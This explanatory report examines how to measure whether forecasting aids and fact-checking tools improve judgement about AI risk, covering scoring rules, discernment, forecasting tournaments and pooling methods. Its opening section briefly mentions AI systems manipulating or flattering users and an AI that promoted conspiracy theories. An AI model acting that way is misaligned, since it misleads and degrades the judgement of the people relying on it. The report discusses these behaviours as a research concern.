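# Whether forecasting aids and information-quality tools improve judgement about AI risks

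## What better judgement means and how an experiment can measure it

Forecasting aids and information-quality tools are meant to improve people's judgement about uncertain or disputed matters, while leaving the final judgement to them. A forecasting aid helps someone put a probability on a future event. It may be an hour of training, a procedure for pooling a team's estimates, or software that searches the news and proposes a number. An information-quality tool helps someone decide whether to believe a claim that is already circulating. It may be a reliability score for the website that published the claim, or a correction that other readers have written beneath a post.

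The risks of artificial intelligence (AI) range from fraud and loss of privacy to the misuse of capable systems in cyberattacks and AI systems that pursue goals nobody intended. An official advising a minister on whether to regulate the most capable systems has to estimate what AI will be able to do and how badly it could go wrong, and much of the information she receives is opinion. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, for instance, collected the judgements of 272 experts by the Delphi method, in which panellists give estimates, see the rest of the panel's answers, and revise their own. There is little empirical evidence about catastrophes in particular, as Lohn (2026) observes in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, so experts often rely on their best guesses.

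A citizen, by contrast, has to decide whether to believe a claim he reads on his phone and whether to pass it on. The claim might be that an AI model has broken out of its developer's computers, or that a new data centre has poisoned a town's water, and the person who wrote it may want to mislead him.

### The case for building these tools

Some of the current interest comes from a worry that AI will itself damage people's judgement. In *AI Epistemic Risks*, Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) describe three ways this could happen. AI systems can persuade and manipulate people, either because someone misuses the systems or because the systems flatter their users. People can let AI think for them and lose the habit of thinking for themselves. AI systems and people can also learn from each other's output in a loop that narrows the range of ideas available to both. The researchers think AI could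 also improve collective reasoning more than any earlier technology, but they do not expect this to happen by default, and they want action before institutions lose the capacity to respond.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has worked out what the helpful versions might look like. For readers like the citizen, Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes five:

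- notes that add context to misleading content anywhere on the internet, on the model of the reader-written notes on the social network X
- highlighting of persuasive but misleading sentences
- track records for public figures
- tests of how honest and unbiased AI systems are
- a way to trace any claim back to its evidence

Cost is not the main obstacle to the notes. Forethought roughly estimates that an AI system could research and draft a note on a post for one to ten US cents, which is trivial for a post with thousands of readers. Highlighting every page that one person reads would cost at least a dollar an hour, and perhaps far more.

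Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) proposes tools for governments and other organisations: software that answers questions about the future as well as a superforecaster (a person with a record of top accuracy in forecasting tournaments), automated scenario planning, and automated analysis of public information about what powerful actors are doing. Forethought's earlier essay *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) argues that hardly anyone in power wants AI to take over or humanity to die out, so most of the danger comes from "unforced errors" by people who underestimate it. Its author would more than halve their estimate of the probability of an AI takeover if they expected people to hold well-calibrated beliefs about the risk.

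That last figure is one person's intuition. The design sketches are proposals, and they assume that people who have such a tool end up with more accurate beliefs than people who do not. Only experiments can check this assumption, and researchers need different measures of accuracy to test the official's beliefs and the citizen's.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure for forecasts is the Brier score. Take the probability that the forecaster stated, subtract 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, square the result, and average over all the questions. For N questions with stated probabilities p and outcomes o:

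Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, a person who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25, and a person who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. Some researchers add up the squared errors without averaging them, as in *Accurate Prediction of Electoral Outcomes* (2017), so Brier scores from different papers are not always on the same scale.

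If the true chance of an event is q and the forecaster says p, her expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term is luck, which no forecaster can remove. The second is her own error, which is zero when p equals q. She therefore expects her best score when she states the probability she believes. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

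Calibration is a narrower quality, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she said 70%, and likewise for her other numbers. Calibration alone does not make her forecasts useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. Her Brier score is 0.21. A colleague who says 80% on some days and 10% on the others, and is right at those rates, is equally well calibrated but has a better score of 0.11. Researchers prefer the Brier score as a summary because it captures this difference.

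The Brier score works well for questions such as rain or elections, where both outcomes are common, but badly for rare disasters, because it depends on the gap in percentage points and ignores ratios. Suppose a disaster has a true chance of 1%. A forecast of 1% has an expected Brier score of 0.0099, and a forecast of 5%, five times too high, has 0.0115. The difference of 0.0016 is the same as between forecasts of 50% and 54% for the toss of a fair coin. The difference between 1% and 5% could easily affect whether a government pays for an expensive precaution, though hardly any decision would change between 50% and 54%.

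The problem is worse with a single question. A disaster with a 1% chance will not happen 99 times in 100, and whenever it does not, a forecast of 0% scores better than the correct forecast of 1%. Even over many questions, the ranking can seem perverse. Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, compares forecasts of 0% and 25% for an event with a true chance of 10%. The Brier score favours 0%, though a person who relied on that forecast would not prepare at all for something that happens one time in ten.

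The main alternative is the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A forecast of 0% for an event that then occurs receives an infinite penalty. For the 1% disaster in the example, the expected penalty is about 0.056 for a 1% forecast and 0.081 for a 5% forecast, a proportionally larger gap than under the Brier score.

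This solves the problem of forecasts that are too low. It helps much less with forecasts that are too high, according to the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They imagine two forecasters who answer separate sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Both know the true probabilities and report them, except that one never goes below 1%, so she reports a one-in-a-million risk as one in a hundred. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each forecaster would have to answer about a hundred million questions for the better one to have a 95% chance of the better score with the logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

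Those numbers depend partly on having the two forecasters answer different questions, which lets chance differences in outcomes outweigh the small difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, most of that chance variation would cancel out, and a rough calculation puts the number for the Brier score nearer a hundred thousand. No tournament comes close to that either, so Narayanan and Kapoor's practical point still holds: a good general track record does not show that a forecaster's very small probabilities are right. Ordinary experiments should also give every group the same questions, to reduce the effect of chance.

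Chance affects scores even when the events are not rare. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) reports simulations in which the forecaster always gives the true probability. With few questions, she can still score worse than someone who answers every question with the share of events that occurred. A trial with a handful of questions is therefore a poor measure of anyone's skill, with or without an aid.

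### Scoring belief in claims

The citizen judges claims that are mostly true or false already, rather than stating probabilities about the future. Researchers typically show participants a set of headlines, ask how much they believe each one or whether they would share it, and compare the answers with the verdicts of professional fact-checkers. They must then decide how to use the ratings to measure judgement.

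Many studies use only false headlines and count a tool as a success if belief in them falls. Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023) explain in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work* that this is misleading, because a person may believe fewer false claims simply by believing less of everything. They recommend measuring discernment, which is the average belief in true claims minus the average belief in false ones.

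Suppose a warning label cuts belief in false claims from 40% to 30% and belief in true claims from 70% to 60%. A study that used only false headlines would find that the label reduced false belief by a quarter. But discernment, the gap between belief in true claims and belief in false ones, is 30 points both with and without the label. The label has produced general scepticism, lowering belief in true and false claims alike, without making readers better at telling them apart.

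A tool that makes people more sceptical of everything can leave them worse off than no tool, because true news is much more common than false news. Suppose a reader sees 95 true claims and 5 false ones. He judges a claim correctly if he believes a true one or doubts a false one. On average, he judges 69.5 claims correctly without the label and 60.5 with it, even though his discernment is unchanged. Rejecting a true claim often also means holding a false belief. For example, someone who rejects accurate reports that a vaccine works will tend to think it does not. Guay and colleagues point out that some propaganda may aim to create a public that trusts nothing.

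A tool that raises belief in all claims, but more in true ones, can have the same effect on discernment as a tool that lowers belief in all claims, but more in false ones. Guay and colleagues therefore want researchers to report discernment first and then the change in true and false belief separately. Subtracting also gives a point of belief in a true claim the same weight as a point of disbelief in a false one, which is a value judgement. In the warning label example, someone who divided instead would find that true claims went from 1.75 times as believable as false ones to twice as believable, and would call the label a success. Researchers can honestly choose either measure, as long as they choose before they see the data.

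### The comparisons a good experiment needs

After choosing a measure, an experimenter needs to compare how well people do alone, how well they do with the aid, and how well the aid does alone, all on the same questions.

Suppose officials get a Brier score of 0.20 working alone and 0.15 with an AI forecasting assistant. The assistant has helped. But if its own forecasts score 0.12, the officials would have done better to copy them. If its own forecasts score 0.18, the officials have improved on them. A study that doesn't test the assistant alone cannot distinguish these cases, which lead to opposite advice about how much officials should defer to it.

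The people-alone result also helps show whether a tool makes judgement worse. A tool may be right most of the time and still do damage when it is wrong, because people follow it anyway, which researchers call overreliance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports the related finding that people who get advice from an AI system are less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice is wrong and they have an incentive to be accurate. An experiment that forces everyone to pick an answer would miss this effect, so it helps to let people decline to answer and to ask the rest how sure they are.

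Experimenters must assign the aid at random, because officials who choose to use a forecasting tool will probably be those who already follow the subject and enjoy numbers, and they would have forecast better than their colleagues even without it. Random assignment evens out such differences on average, including those nobody thought to measure. Testing the same people before and after they see the aid is a weaker test, because their second answers also benefit from a second look at the question and perhaps from another week's news. A careful experimenter gives the comparison group the same second look and the same amount of time.

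### From an accurate tool to a better decision

A tool can pass a test of its own accuracy and still leave the official's advice or the citizen's vote exactly as they were. For it to help, four conditions must hold:

1. The tool is accurate.
2. People use it.
3. When they use it, they move towards the truth.
4. Their decisions change as a result.

The tool leads to a better decision only when all four conditions hold. If each held in half of all cases, independently of the others, the tool would lead to a better decision in one case out of sixteen.

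Accuracy is easiest to measure when the correct answer eventually becomes known. Developers can check forecasts of next month's events against what happened and use the results to improve their software. A note on a contested post is harder to check, because someone has to decide what the right note would have been. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* treats this difficulty as a lasting problem for the whole field, because without a good measure of quality, developers may build a tool that satisfies users but misleads them.

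The second condition is that people adopt the tools. Tools for citizens do the most good when they reach many people, but Forethought concedes that most people won't care enough to seek them out, so the tools are more likely to reach them through platforms they already use. In a ministry, an official has to stake her reputation on new software before anyone else will use it. Forethought also worries that a mediocre or biased tool could win people's trust early and keep it, and such a tool does more harm the more people use it.

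A tool can change minds in either direction, but researchers who report that a tool "changed minds" sometimes take the third condition for granted. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that conversations with an AI system could raise belief in a conspiracy theory as well as lower it.

There is much less evidence about decisions. Most experiments on misinformation take place in surveys or laboratories and end with a rating on a screen. Tay and colleagues (2023), in *A focus shift in the evaluation of misinformation interventions*, warn that a remedy may work on one type of misinformation but not another, or change one outcome but not another. For example, a citizen may stop believing a story but still share it because it is funny, and an official may accept a higher estimate of risk without changing the decision,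 because her minister has already made it.

Experiments on individuals would miss one possible benefit. Forethought expects most of the good to come from the effect on speakers, because politicians and companies would mislead less often if they knew that every reader would see the correction. A trial that randomly gives 500 readers a tool can't detect this, since nobody changes what they say for the sake of 500 readers. The deterrent effect is so far a conjecture, and we can't tell from modest results in such trials whether the effects would be larger at scale.

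### Why AI risk is a hard case

Many of these methods depend on learning the outcome while the experiment is still running, which isn't possible for the most serious AI risks. An existential catastrophe (human extinction, or a collapse from which humanity does not recover) would happen at most once, perhaps decades from now, and nobody would be able to calculate the forecasters' Brier scores afterwards.

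Forecasters usually begin from a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no past events are similar enough to extinction by AI. People have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and industrial accidents, but none of these helps much in estimating whether humans could lose control of a machine more capable than themselves. The lack of similar events also undermines any appeal to a forecaster's record. Someone with an excellent record of predicting elections would persuade nobody that aliens will land within a year, because that record is no evidence of skill at predicting alien landings.

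The analogy is fair for extinction but weaker for the many nearer questions about events that might precede it, such as whether an AI system will pass a given test by next summer or whether a company will report a serious incident this year. These questions have past cases to draw on and answers that come soon, so an experimenter can score an aid on them in the ordinary way. She cannot establish, however, that an official who improves on these questions has also become better at judging the risk of extinction.

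Reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say, is one proposed way to avoid waiting for outcomes. In tests on questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies, it produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that result but doubt that it extends to AI extinction. The method assumes that more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth, and there may be little evidence about AI extinction for them to examine.

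Researchers who study beliefs about AI catastrophe therefore tend to measure whether people change their estimates or move closer to those they disagree with, rather than whether the estimates are accurate. The best-known example is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. At its end, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The organisers paid participants for persuading one another, but few changed their minds, according to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. That isn't necessarily a failure, since anyone whose estimate was already right would have become less accurate by changing it.

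Agreement would have been just as hard to interpret. Suppose two experts start at 2% and 20% and settle on 18% after a debate. If the true chance was near 2%, the more persuasive expert has made the other's good forecast worse. If they had met exactly halfway, their average squared error would have fallen whatever the truth was, but an official could have got the same improvement without a debate by averaging the two forecasts.

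## Training, teamwork and pooling for human forecasters

The best-tested forecasting aids come from a series of tournaments that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, sponsored between 2011 and 2015. Five university research groups competed to give the most accurate probabilities for events around the world. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) point out in *Forecasting Tournaments* that such tournaments let individuals, teams and algorithms compete on equal terms. One of the groups, the Good Judgment Project, produced the best forecasts in each of the first two years. It also randomly assigned volunteers to different kinds of help.

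### Training and teams

The volunteers in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) were recruited through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs, and were not intelligence analysts. All had at least a bachelor's degree, 83% were men, and nearly two thirds had done some postgraduate study. Over the first two years they chose from 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would lose office in Italy before January 2012, and they could revise a forecast until the question closed. The project paid them for taking part, regardless of their accuracy, but showed them their own Brier scores and the best scores in their group.

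Some volunteers began the year with a probability training module of about 45 minutes. They learned to start from the base rate in a comparison class, a set of similar past cases. For a question about a deadly clash in the South or East China Sea within four months, this means counting how many earlier four-month periods had one. They also learned to average estimates from models, polls and expert panels, to extend trends, and to watch for overconfidence. Later versions added advice on when to update a forecast. In the first year, other volunteers took scenario training, which had them imagine a wider range of futures and check that their probabilities did not total more than 100%.

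The project also varied how much contact the volunteers had with each other. Some worked alone, some worked alone but could see the crowd's forecasts, and some worked in online teams of up to 25 people, who shared news articles and criticised each other's reasoning. In the first year, people who saw the crowd's forecasts were more accurate than those who worked without them, and team members were more accurate still. Teams therefore seem to benefit both from seeing other people's forecasts and from discussing them. Team members also had extra instruction in how to criticise and explain forecasts, so the measured effect of teamwork includes some effect of training.

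The table gives average Brier scores from the second year for questions open for at least a month. Mellers and colleagues used a version of the score that runs from 0 to 2, so the table halves their figures.

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Alone, trained | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| Team, untrained | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
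| Team, trained | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

Training lowered the scores of people who worked alone by about 8% (lower scores are better). Teamwork lowered scores by 17% in the first week and 38% in the last. For people already in teams, training made a difference only in the middle weeks. Waiting helped more than either training or teamwork. The scores of untrained people working alone improved from 0.230 to 0.130 as the closing date approached and more news came in.

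The superforecasters were the 60 best performers of the first year, whom the project placed in five teams of 12. In their first week, they were about as accurate as untrained individuals were in their last. Because they were selected for their performance, the experiment cannot separate the effect of working together from the effect of their personal qualities. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) reports that forecasting skill was surprisingly consistent over time, and that cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness predicted it. The superforecasters also worked much harder, making an average of 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams.

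Trained forecasters were more accurate than untrained ones in each of the tournament's four years, by 10 to 12% in the first two and by 6 to 7% in the last two. Untrained volunteers who returned after a year of forecasting were no more accurate than new ones.

It is less clear which part of the training worked. In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which of ten principles they had used for each forecast. Forecasts that used comparison classes were more accurate, while the advice about politics, such as studying the most powerful people involved, had no detectable benefit. But the forecasters chose when to use each principle, and they may have used comparison classes when good ones were easy to find.

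Volunteers could choose which questions to answer, which is a weakness in the whole experiment. In the first year, trained volunteers attempted fewer questions than untrained ones, and the third-year training included advice to pick questions on which they had an advantage. The researchers compared each forecast with others on the same question, which corrects for a preference for easy questions but not for people skipping the subjects they know least about. An official usually has to answer the question her minister asks, so she might gain less from the same training.

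The China Sea question also shows how the aids can fail. The best forecasters began at about 20%, close to the base rate, and lowered their estimates as weeks passed without incident. Then, in December 2011, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 0.72 on this question, about what a steady forecast of 15% would have earned, and untrained individuals scored slightly better at 0.66. The trained teams may still have reasoned well, since an event with a 15% chance happens about one time in seven. But habits that improve the average score can worsen scores on surprising events, which matter most to someone worried about disasters.

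### Pooling several forecasts

An official who has several forecasts can often improve on them by combining them, without any training or discussion. The simplest methods are to take the mean or the median, which is the middle forecast when all are ranked. For forecasts of 60%, 70% and 80%, both are 70%. The median's advantage is that one extreme forecast hardly affects it.

A third method averages the log-odds:

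1. Convert each probability to odds, by dividing the chance that the event happens by the chance that it does not. The three forecasts become 1.5, 2.33 and 4.
2. Take the natural logarithm of each, which gives 0.41, 0.85 and 1.39.
3. Average these, which gives 0.88.
4. Convert back. Odds of e^0.88 are about 2.41, and 2.41 divided by 3.41 is about 71%.

This method gives more weight to confident forecasts. If the third forecaster had said 99% rather than 80%, the median would still be 70%, but the mean would rise to 76% and the log-odds average to 88%. A single forecast of exactly 0% or 100% would determine the result because its log-odds are infinite, so analysts usually replace such forecasts with slightly less extreme ones.

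Extremising goes one step further and pushes the pooled forecast away from 50%. In the example, multiplying the average of 0.88 by 1.5 gives 1.32, which converts back to about 79%. In general, for N forecasts p and a multiplier a:

pooled log-odds = a × (1/N) × Σ ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ))

Analysts extremise because each forecaster knows only part of what the group knows. Suppose all three started at 50% and each found a separate piece of evidence. Someone who had all three pieces would multiply the odds, get 1.5 × 2.33 × 4 = 14, and say 93%. If the three had instead read the same article and interpreted it differently, there would be no extra evidence to combine, and 71% would be reasonable. A multiplier of 1.5 is a compromise between these cases, and a careful analyst would set it by testing different values on past questions. The Good Judgment Project's best formula, as Mellers and colleagues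 describe it, extremised the pooled forecast, gave some forecasters more weight than others, and discounted older forecasts.

Extremising makes a pooled forecast worse when forecasters share most of their information, because it counts the same evidence more than once. Forecasts from a team that has talked for weeks therefore need less extremising than forecasts from strangers. Extremising also does harm when the pooled forecast is already too confident. If the correct probability is 71%, moving the forecast to 79% worsens the expected Brier score by about 0.007, and worsens the actual score by far more if the event does not happen.

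The most serious problem arises with rare events, because the usual formula uses 50% as the neutral starting point. Suppose three forecasters know that an event has a base rate of 1%, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that raises their estimate to 10%. Someone with all three pieces would put the chance at about 93%. Averaging the log-odds gives 10%, and extremising by a factor of 1.5 lowers this to 3.6%, when the combined evidence should raise it. A better formula would push the forecast away from the base rate, but the forecasters would then have to agree on a base rate.

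### Why these aids worked

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) uses a game to illustrate three ways forecasts can go wrong: lack of information, bias and noise. A researcher tosses a fair coin twice, and a forecaster gives the probability of two heads. If she knows nothing else, she should say 25%. If she learns the result of the first toss, she should say 0% after tails and 50% after heads, and this information improves her score. If she wrongly believes that the coin favours heads, she is biased, and her forecasts are too high on average. Her forecasts are noisy if she mistakes the result of an unrelated toss for that of the first, because she again says 0% or 50%, but the changes in her forecast are unrelated to the outcome.

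The forecaster's expected Brier score is about 0.19 when she knows nothing and 0.13 when she knows the first toss. It is 0.20 if she believes heads comes up 60% of the time, and 0.25 if she reacts to the unrelated toss, which is as bad as saying 50% every time. Reacting to irrelevant evidence can worsen a forecaster's score more than a moderate bias does.

Nobody can separate bias from noise in a single forecast, but it becomes possible over many questions. The model assumes that each event has a hidden value Z*, and that the event happens if Z* is above zero. Each forecaster has her own estimate Z₀ of this value, which she turns into a probability. Then:

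- bias = mean of Z₀ − mean of Z*
- information = covariance of Z₀ and Z*
- noise = variance of Z₀ − covariance of Z₀ and Z*

A group is biased if its forecasts are too high or too low on average, informed if they rise and fall with what happens, and noisy if they rise and fall for other reasons. Satopää and colleagues applied the model to the Good Judgment Project's forecasts from 30 days before each question closed. The table shows how much each aid lowered the comparison group's Brier score through changes in bias, information and noise.

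| Aid | Less noise | Less bias | More information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, for people working alone | 6.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Teamwork, for trained people | 8.1% | 6.0% | 3.8% |
| Superforecaster teams, against ordinary trained teams | 16.9% | 10.0% | 6.4% |

Nearly all of the training's benefit came from reducing noise, although it was meant to correct biases. Satopää and colleagues suspect that it helped people turn vague hunches into numbers more consistently. A forecaster who realises that 95% means odds of 19 to 1, and 90% only 9 to 1, is less likely to pick between them at random. This explanation is a guess. The model's "noise" could also include systematic errors that the model does not represent. The researchers tested the model on simulated data and compared it with simpler versions that left out noise or bias, which fitted worse.

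Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging improves accuracy almost entirely by reducing noise. Random errors in different directions cancel out, but a bias that everyone shares remains. Prediction markets, in which people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, also reduce bias and extract more information. Because training and averaging both remove noise, their gains probably overlap, and an official who can average 50 untrained forecasters may gain little by training them first.

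Most groups in this tournament gave change too high a probability. Only about 19% of the questions ended with a departure from the status quo. Someone who answered 19% to every question would have scored about 0.15, which is better than trained people working alone (0.19 at this stage) and almost as good as trained teams (0.14). That person would have had to guess the rate in advance, but any guess between 10% and 30% would have scored 0.17 or better. Superforecasters, at 0.08, did far better than this simple rule.

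### A standard procedure that did not help

Intelligence agencies had their own aids long before these tournaments. One of the best known is the "analysis of competing hypotheses", which US and British government handbooks recommend to guard against confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. The analyst draws a table with the possible explanations across the top and the evidence down the side, and marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation. She then prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it, regardless of how much evidence supports it.

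Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, tested the procedure on 50 British intelligence analysts, most of them fairly new to the job. Half, chosen at random, took a half-day course in it and then had to use it, while the rest worked as they liked. The task was to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. The analysts knew each tribe's share of the population, 12 facts about the man, such as the languages he spoke, and how common each fact was in each tribe. Assuming the facts were independent, the researchers calculated the correct probabilities as 46%, 31%, 15% and 8%.

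The procedure did not help analysts identify the most likely tribe. Nine of the 25 who used it chose correctly, compared with eight of the 24 who worked without it and whose choice was clear. Only three of the 25 who used it took the size of the tribes into account, compared with 13 of the 25 who worked without it. The procedure has no step for base rates, and people who follow a list of steps may stop thinking about whatever is missing from it. Nineteen of the 25 also departed from the procedure by counting evidence in favour as well as against.

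The analysts also wrote down a probability for each tribe. These should have added up to 100%, but the total averaged 177% with the procedure and 154% without it. The average error was 26 percentage points with the procedure and 21 without, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The procedure made analysts much better at judging which facts were useful, but it did not improve their probabilities.

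Simple arithmetic, which required no training, helped far more. Adjusting each analyst's four numbers to add up to 100% cut the average error by 35%, and averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts brought the total reduction to 61%.

This was one experiment with one artificial puzzle, in which some explanations were much more likely than others from the start. Dhami and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure will depart from the correct answer in such cases. It might do better when analysts could overlook an explanation altogether, which this task did not test because it listed the four tribes. Dhami and colleagues also review an earlier experiment with 24 people, in which the procedure reduced confirmation bias in people without analytic experience but not in experienced analysts. Neither experiment supports the confidence that the handbooks place in the procedure.

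### How far the gains carry over to AI risk

The Good Judgment Project's questions covered topics such as wars, elections, bond yields and epidemics, and stayed open for 102 days on average and 418 at most. Forecasters saw their scores regularly and could learn from their mistakes. Near-term questions about AI are similar in these ways, so training, teamwork and pooling should help with them too, though the tournament did not test this directly.

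Forecasters get no feedback on questions about catastrophe in 2050 or 2100 and, as the previous section explained, have no useful comparison class for them. They also never get past the equivalent of a question's "first week", when everyone in the tournament was least accurate. Even forecasts of 100% made in the first fifth of a question's life were right only about 70% of the time.

Noise reduction is the most likely benefit to carry over to AI risks, because it seems to depend on how people turn beliefs into numbers rather than on the subject. Researchers could partly test this without waiting for outcomes by asking trained and untrained people for the chance of an AI catastrophe twice, some weeks apart and in different words, and comparing how closely each person's answers agree. They could also check whether each person's probabilities for separate kinds of catastrophe add up to their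 total. More consistent answers would not prove that the forecasts were right, since people can repeat the same error.

Bias is more worrying. Teams in the tournament became less biased mainly by expecting less change. That was right there, because four out of five questions ended with the status quo. If AI changes the world faster than past experience suggests, expecting less change would make forecasts worse, and pooling them would not reveal the error.

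The choice of pooling formula also matters much more for small probabilities. Suppose three experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The mean is 3.7%. The median is 1%, and averaging the log-odds gives almost the same figure. Extremising that average by a factor of 1.5 gives 0.1%. The highest result is about 35 times the lowest, although all of them come from the same three forecasts. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament reported medians, so its headline figures also depend on this choice. In an ordinary tournament, researchers could find the best formula by testing each one on hundreds of questions with known answers, but they have no such questions for catastrophes.

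## Tournaments and structured disagreement about AI risk

When an official pools several forecasts of AI catastrophe into a single number, she can no longer see how far apart the forecasters were. In 2022 and 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which develops forecasting methods, brought together people who disagreed about AI risk and had them argue at length. Its researchers wanted to learn whether argument would narrow the gap and, if not, which future events might narrow it.

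### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. The organisers put 172 questions to 169 people, either superforecasters or experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that people who debate AI policy assume the risks are big enough to matter, but rarely state the probability they start from. He and his colleagues wanted to record those probabilities.

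The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of deliberation. Forecasters worked alone at first and later in teams, some of which mixed superforecasters with experts. The incentives favoured accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate, though nobody can yet check either for questions about 2100.

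*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that, at the end of the tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe before 2100 at 12%, and the median superforecaster put it at 2.13%. A catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. For extinction, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The experts' median was about six times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and about eight times for extinction. Experts also gave higher probabilities than superforecasters for extinction from nuclear weapons and biological threats, but the difference was much larger for AI.

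Neither group persuaded the other much. The two groups often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years but still disagreed about extinction, so different short-run forecasts did not fully explain their long-run disagreement.

### How the near-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025 the organisers could check 38 of the 172 questions against what had happened. Four of these concerned AI benchmarks: scores on tests of mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading (QuALITY), and the first gold-medal performance by an AI system at the International Mathematical Olympiad, in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

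| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on these four questions, but both groups did far worse than if they had answered 50% each time. If we treat each outcome as an event that either happened or did not, the experts' Brier score is about 0.58 and the superforecasters' is about 0.82, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. For the Olympiad, the experts had expected a gold medal in 2030 and the superforecasters in 2035.

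Both groups overestimated progress on climate technology, the opposite of their mistake on AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The superforecasters were closer on both questions. They seem to have generally expected less change than the experts, which made their forecasts less accurate than the experts' on AI but more accurate on climate technology.

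Across all 38 questions, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering within their own field. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which is small enough to be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose average score would have been at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants.

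However, individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not occur. Predicting that a rare event won't happen usually earns a good score, so the success of the "no change" rule on questions about such events is poor evidence that it is a good way to judge danger.

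Taking the median of the participants' forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly equivalent to moving from the middle of the field to the 84th percentile. There is weak evidence that the median forecasts were more accurate than assuming no change, but they were no more accurate than extending the trend line. An official with a question about a measurable quantity should probably extend the trend line before convening a panel, then ask the panel why the trend might not continue.

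### Short-run accuracy and long-run beliefs

The organisers also tested whether accurate forecasters held different views about the long run. They sorted participants into four groups by accuracy on the resolved questions and compared each group's estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

Overall accuracy in the tournament does not support the argument, which someone who doubts the danger might make, that the best forecasters are the least worried. Nor does it support the argument, which someone who fears the danger might make, that the people who foresaw AI's progress are the most worried. The Forecasting Research Institute concludes that short-run accuracy is, so far, limited evidence about whose long-run estimates to trust.

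Forecasting skill could still improve accuracy on long-run questions even if it is uncorrelated with what forecasters believe. Suppose the true risk is 2%, the skilled forecasters all say 2%, and half of the unskilled say 0.2% and half say 20%. On a logarithmic scale both groups average 2%, so skill and belief are uncorrelated, yet the skilled forecasters are far more accurate. To look for this pattern, a researcher would have to compare the spread of estimates within each group, because the typical estimate would be the same in both.

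The test was also weak. With 169 people, chance alone can move a correlation by about 0.15 in either direction. Thirty-eight questions measure each person's skill only roughly, which pulls any real correlation towards zero, and skill varied little because the participants were all fairly good at forecasting. The score also mixes subjects, so a forecaster could score well by doubting that hydrogen would become cheap while knowing little about AI.

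More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The results will test forecasts made eight years ahead, but 2030 is still far from 2100.

### Eight weeks of structured argument

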